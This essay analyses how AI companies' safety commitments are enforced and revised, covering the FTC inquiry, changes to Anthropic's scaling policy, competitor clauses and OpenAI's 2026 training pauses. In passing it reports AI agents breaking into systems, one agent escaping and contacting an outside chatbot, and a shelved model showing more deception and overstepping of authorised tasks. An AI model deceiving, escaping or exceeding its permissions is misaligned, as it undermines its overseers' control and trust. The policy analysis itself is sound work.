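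### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can also act against broken promises. A company deceives consumers if it makes a misleading claim that matters to their decisions, even if no law required it to make the claim. A voluntary safety commitment can therefore have legal consequences if the company advertises it and does not keep it.

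On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Technology leaders had signed an accord on self-regulation at the White House the day before (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). In mid-October an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

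The demands run to 50 pages for each company. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the FTC is seeking documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said individuals at other AI companies had received such demands but did not name them.

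The FTC has confirmed a consumer protection inquiry but said little more, so it is unclear whether it is investigating broken safety frameworks as such. It requested marketing materials along with records of incidents and safeguards, which suggests that investigators want to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. But they could equally be looking for misleading claims about privacy or price.

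The Federal Trade Commission usually cannot fine a company for its first deceptive claim. It first obtains an order forbidding the conduct, then can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks that order. Facebook agreed to such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken the order. Enforcing promises that Facebook had written itself took seven years, but the penalty was thousands of times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

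Few consumers read a safety framework before they buy a chatbot subscription, so a company could argue that breaking one of its clauses misled nobody. That argument would be weaker if the claim appeared in an advertisement or a sales presentation. Consumer law also protects customers better than it protects strangers. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's portal, the hospital may never have dealt with the agent's developer.

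Enforcement that depends on officials' discretion raises another difficulty. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi writes that the agency's focus on the company appears to confirm this. The demands to people at other companies count somewhat against that reading. But if a company believes that officials will pursue it whether or not it keeps its promises, keeping them gains it little. Deterrence depends on the difference between the two chances:

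cost of complying < (chance of a penalty after a breach − chance of a penalty without one) × penalty

If a company expects a 30% chance of a penalty for breaking its promises and a 20% chance even if it keeps them, only the ten-point difference deters a breach. A $100 million penalty then deters as much as a $10 million penalty that is always imposed on companies in breach and never on others. Predictable standards and published reasons for each case would widen that difference without raising the fine.

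### Whether companies promise less when promises bind

When the law turns a company's own promises into duties, the company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Gallagher thinks Anthropic has done this. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* to satisfy the law, instead of submitting its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. By her account, the new document is much thinner. It defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the detailed commitments stay in the voluntary policy. She concludes that if the most safety-conscious company uses a binding law to minimise its commitments, the others will follow.

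Legal penalties give companies a reason to make vaguer promises. A company that voluntarily promises to finish a test within 30 days and takes 32 can publish an apology. Under SB 53 the same delay could be a violation, so a cautious lawyer would replace "30 days" with "in a timely manner", which is harder for the public to check.

The fine is probably too small to be the motive for writing vaguer promises, however. Suppose a framework contains 20 precise promises, each with a 5% chance of being accidentally breached in a given year. The company should expect one breach a year, with a fine of at most $1 million. Gallagher argues that this maximum does little to deter companies as large as OpenAI and Anthropic. If she is right, it should also give them little reason to make their promises vaguer. The thinner document would then need another explanation, such as fear of the lawsuits that could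 follow an official finding, lawyers' ordinary caution, or a wish to stay free to change course.

A company can also have an honest reason to keep its voluntary policy separate from its binding framework. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it said its voluntary policy would continue to reflect what it considered best practice, even beyond what regulations require. Companies might stop publishing aspirations if they had to make all of them binding. If Anthropic falsely claimed to follow the voluntary policy, that could still be a misleading statement under SB 53 or deception under consumer law. But a customer or regulator could easily mistake the detailed voluntary policy for the binding framework, and a company has little reason to correct them.

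OpenAI, by contrast, promised more in its legal document than in its voluntary framework, at least in breadth, but apparently did not carry out the broader promise. The legal document covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, while the voluntary framework, by the Midas Project's account, does not assess loss of control. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. These cases suggest that binding force raises the minimum that companies promise and may lower the maximum that any of them will promise in a form a court can enforce. Nobody can yet say which effect is larger, because there are so few companies and they also face pressure from customers and competitors.

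A legal minimum for what a framework must contain would work better than a ban on adopting a binding framework weaker than the company's public policy. A company might respond to the ban by deleting the stronger policy, but it could not go below a legal minimum by rewriting its own text. Gallagher compares the problem with accounting, where no public company writes the rules of its own audit. In the United States, an independent board with technical expertise writes them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. She also cites a proposal by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in which the government would decide what results regulation must achieve and licensed private bodies would compete to develop the methods.

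A legal minimum would limit how far a company can weaken its binding framework, but the company would still decide what to promise above that minimum. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause from its voluntary policy, which SB 53 had not made binding, so fear of legal liability cannot be the only reason companies retreat from demanding promises.

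## Why costly promises are rewritten under competition

A company that writes its own safety rules can avoid breaking one by changing it first. The temptation is greatest with promises to stop work once a model reaches some level of danger, because the company gives up almost nothing until a model gets close to that level.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a safety promise will require it to pause in the next two years, at a cost of $200 million. The expected cost of the promise is $10 million, and the trust it brings from customers, recruits and governments may be worth more than that. Two years later the company has grown, a pause would cost $2 billion, and the chance of having to pause is 90%. The expected cost is now $1.8 billion. The company has already benefited from much of the goodwill, and rewriting the promise would hurt its reputation, but probably by less than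 $1.8 billion.

Much of this disadvantage comes from competition. If every developer pauses for two weeks, their order stays the same, but if only one pauses, the others gain two weeks on it.

### A race between two developers

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back until their safeguards are ready or to race ahead. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

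| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by racing, getting 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each by holding back together. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises doesn't solve it, because a company that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing.

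Now suppose that racing alone brings 2 points instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoid the less tested model or a regulator fines its maker. A company that expects its rival to hold back now does better by holding back too, with 3 points against 2. If it expects the rival to race, it still prefers to race. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then on average

holding back is worth 3p

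racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

so holding back is better if p is above 50%. Mutual assurance is now enough, because two companies that are each fairly confident in the other will both hold back. In the original game, racing is worth 1 + 3p, which is more than 3p however confident they are.

A conditional promise, "we will hold back if you do", works only if each developer can see what the other is doing. Suppose the two developers play the original game every month, and each starts to race as soon as it catches the other racing. A developer that races in secret gains one point a month (4 instead of 3), then loses two points a month (1 instead of 3) once its rival finds out and races too. If the rival notices after one month, the cheat is worse off by the end of the second. If the rival takes a year to notice, the cheat gains 12 points. It would take six months of both racing to cancel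 that gain, and by then the cheat's lead may be permanent.

The companies must also agree in advance on what triggers the promise, what each must then do, when the restriction ends and who settles disputes.

Most of this is missing in AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that their proposals depend on collaboration and, to some extent, on regulation.

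The Future of Life Institute examined earlier calls by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for a pause. The companies would stop only if several well-funded rivals, including some in the United States and China, stopped at the same time on the same verifiable terms. None offered to stop first, and none specified what would start or end a pause or who would decide.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

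In its policy of September 2023, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It still described the policy this way in version 2.2, from May 2025. Many readers took this to mean the company would pause whenever its safeguards were not ready.

GovAI explains that Anthropic's promise always had an exception. At first, the company could loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could also lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the American government to act.

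Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still promises to keep its protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. But it now recommends that the industry defend model weights against hackers working for powerful states, and says it cannot commit to doing this alone.

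Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have one can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. A single secretive competitor would rule out the second situation.

GovAI describes this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them because of its competitors. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because that uncertainty used to be a reason to keep the safeguards and now leaves Anthropic free to proceed.

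Since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic may also pause in other situations. In version 3.4, from July, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but neither statement requires it to.

The timing suggests that the old rules had begun to constrain Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to show how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation.

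But Anthropic had other reasons for the change. Version 3.0's main author had been pushing for it for about a year, and the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 although the model had not crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 also added a requirement to publish a risk report every three to six months.

An earlier revision shows that a looser rule can be defensible. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed tests. That may well be true, but the company alone decided that the rule was the problem.

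### Competitor clauses at other companies

By October 2025, at least six companies' frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to a model's risk relative to competitors' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traces how these passages developed.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework added a clause that lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are stronger.

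In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a statement that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. It removed the statement in September 2025 but still allowed itself to lower the security of a model whose abilities did not meaningfully exceed those of public models with weaker security.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, made the exception part of the threshold. A model counted as "critical" only if a catastrophe would not happen without it. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's might never qualify, however much harm it could do. Williams and colleagues note that Meta did not explain how it applied this test.

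The argument for such clauses is that a terrorist who can already get help from an unprotected model gains little if a second company removes its safeguards. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the unprotected model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both. Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users. The risk of losing control can add up too. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

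A company would also have to assess its rival's model and safeguards, even though developers already struggle to assess their own. It has a commercial reason to overrate the rival model's abilities and underrate the rival's safeguards, since both errors justify spending less on its own safeguards.

Even accurate comparisons could lower standards across the industry. If companies take turns accepting a 5% increase over the current level of risk, ten increases raise the risk by 63%, although each looks small. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than its rival would stop it from dropping to the rival's standards, but its own could still end up only slightly above those of the least careful developer.

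The Future of Life Institute's experts concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and accused them of a "moving goalpost". Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI and that several of the experts share its concerns. The criticism is clearly justified for Anthropic's text, but Google DeepMind's 2025 revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others.

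### The case for dropping the pause rule

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it by arguing that the old rule made it harder for Anthropic to be honest about its models. If the company had declared that a model had crossed a higher threshold, it would have had to slow down or stop, perhaps for years, because it saw no other way to protect the model's weights from state hackers in time. Staff therefore felt pressure to find that models were not dangerous, and Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected that pressure to grow.

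He also doubts that a lone pause would achieve much, because evidence of danger tends to be ambiguous. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological misuse when it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks that if the company had paused during this "grey zone", the public would mostly have seen a false alarm and competitors would have continued.

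Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism. The policy argues that if careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because a public goal got many busy departments to cooperate. From this he concludes that companies should make ambitious but achievable promises. An unachievable promise encourages people to meet only its literal terms or to abandon it when the time comes. GovAI, which at first disliked the new version, came to a similar view and prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

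The policy describes the race as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back. Karnofsky disagrees, saying that today's situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a lone pause as an opportunity. But rivals in a prisoner's dilemma would do that too. His objection holds only if some of these companies would also refuse a joint pause, and in that case better assurances would not be enough.

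### The critics' replies

Some commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a commitment is worthless if the company can change it at any time. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that its promise was binding, but he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. He had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally.

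Both sides have a point. The text did contain an exception, and Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it. But readers who had heard from employees that the promise was binding had little reason to check the footnotes.

The critics also reject the idea that companies must accept existing political conditions. One argued that Anthropic's leaders could have helped build support for a pause by publicly calling for one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan for a slowdown seven months later, after a researcher's resignation had drawn attention to the danger. Another commenter pointed to the leaders' financial interest in the company, which is a good reason to want someone else to judge their argument, though it does not refute it.

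Gallagher argues that the policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the cost.

Karnofsky's strongest point is about honesty, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to remove the pause. Staff felt pressure because the company was judging whether its own model was dangerous and would suffer if it concluded that it was. Anthropic could have kept the pause and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. That would not have clarified ambiguous evidence or held back competitors, and qualified assessors are scarce, but it would have addressed the conflict of interest directly. Removing the pause makes it easier to report danger frankly, but it also makes the report less likely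 to change what the company does.

### When OpenAI stopped

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any frontier company would pause alone for a significant time because of such a policy. Six months later OpenAI paused for two weeks. Anthropic, its closest rival, said on 14 August that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

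The August pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the newest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, at which OpenAI's framework requires a halt to development.

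The break-in was probably the main cause of OpenAI's two-week pause. The company's 18 August announcement describes the pause in the past tense. If it was over by then, it began no later than 4 August, three days before OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical abilities. The threshold for critical abilities probably still mattered, since OpenAI applied its strictest security to Astra and left many of the model's workloads suspended.

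Pressure from employees may also have contributed. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause.

The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, followed the escape of an AI agent that contacted an outside chatbot. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools, while ChatGPT continued as normal. The company decided not to restart the training run involved. It later cut off internet access for all frontier training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

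An incident clearly set off this pause, but circumstances had also changed since July. Early that month, OpenAI had resumed its evaluations three days after agents crashed an internal server. In September, it stopped for eleven days over an escape that it considered less serious than earlier incidents. By then it had stricter monitoring rules, state and federal investigators were watching it, and its chief executive had just endorsed a slower pace. Its rule on serious alerts applied only to the activity concerned, and nothing OpenAI had published required a company-wide pause.

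The third case comes closest to a company keeping a written standard at its own expense. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had announced in August that it would require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, so the standard was partly a response to the summer's incidents.

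OpenAI has not published a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly it applied the standard. It also had a commercial reason to hold back a model that customers might find unreliable. The delay was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but it was still a real sacrifice. Huamani and Chan report that OpenAI also put off going public this year while it continued its safety work.

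Anthropic also made sacrifices after its models' break-ins. According to the Chinese report, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training. These cases are evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop for months before anything had gone wrong, which is what the old pause rule implied.

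### Exceptions with a price

Trade treaties face a similar problem, because a government may sincerely promise low tariffs and later face a surge of imports that threatens a politically powerful industry. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) that an escape clause can make such a treaty easier to sign and more likely to last. The clause lets a government suspend its promise for a time, but the government must accept a penalty, such as having to compensate its trading partners. By accepting the penalty, it also signals that it intends to comply again later.

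The price of an exception has to be high enough to discourage routine use and low enough that a government in trouble will pay it instead of abandoning the treaty. Suppose keeping a safety promise usually costs a company $10 million, but $200 million in a rare emergency, and breaking it outright costs $100 million in lost trust. If the exception costs $50 million, the company keeps its promise in normal times and pays for the exception in an emergency. If the exception is free, the company always uses it. If it costs $500 million, the company breaks the promise in an emergency, because that is cheaper than keeping it or paying for the exception.

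Attaching demanding conditions to an exception works only if the company cannot more easily rewrite the promise. Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to tell the public about the danger and lobby for regulation before it could use the exception for competitors. It rewrote the policy instead. Karnofsky considered waiting to use the exception but feared that nobody would react, and that other developers would learn to drop their promises when they became inconvenient. GovAI warns that developers could learn the same lesson from the rewrite.

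A notice period would make promises harder to rewrite. Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect, and California's SB 53 allows companies to publish one up to 30 days later. If a company had to announce any weaker rule 90 days in advance, and it discovered a week before launch that a model had crossed a threshold, it could not change the rule in time. It could still change a bad rule, and in a real emergency it could pay to use an exception.

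Requiring a company to publish its reasons is easier but puts less pressure on it. Anthropic explained version 3.0 at length and clarified two passages in April in response to readers' comments. Despite the criticism, it did not bring back the pause.

Anthropic places modest conditions on the use of arguments about competitors. If such an argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed despite high risk across the industry, the company must publish a comparison with its rivals and describe its efforts to obtain regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must also approve the report. Requiring an outside review before release or a large payment into a fund for independent testing would be stricter. But the company could delete these terms too, unless a contract or law required them.

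Only a joint commitment directly changes what competitors do. *Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI proposal, would have all frontier developers pause certain work when tests find sufficiently dangerous abilities. This is the best answer to Kaplan's objection to acting alone, but also the hardest to arrange. Huamani and Chan list foreign competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles. Companies that agree to delay products may also worry about competition law.

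Two developers could start with a smaller arrangement. METR now has some access to both Anthropic and OpenAI. With their permission, it could confirm to each that the other had finished an agreed test before releasing a model, without sharing the results or any trade secrets. This would let each company check whether the other was keeping its word, but it would not reassure either about Google or a Chinese rival.
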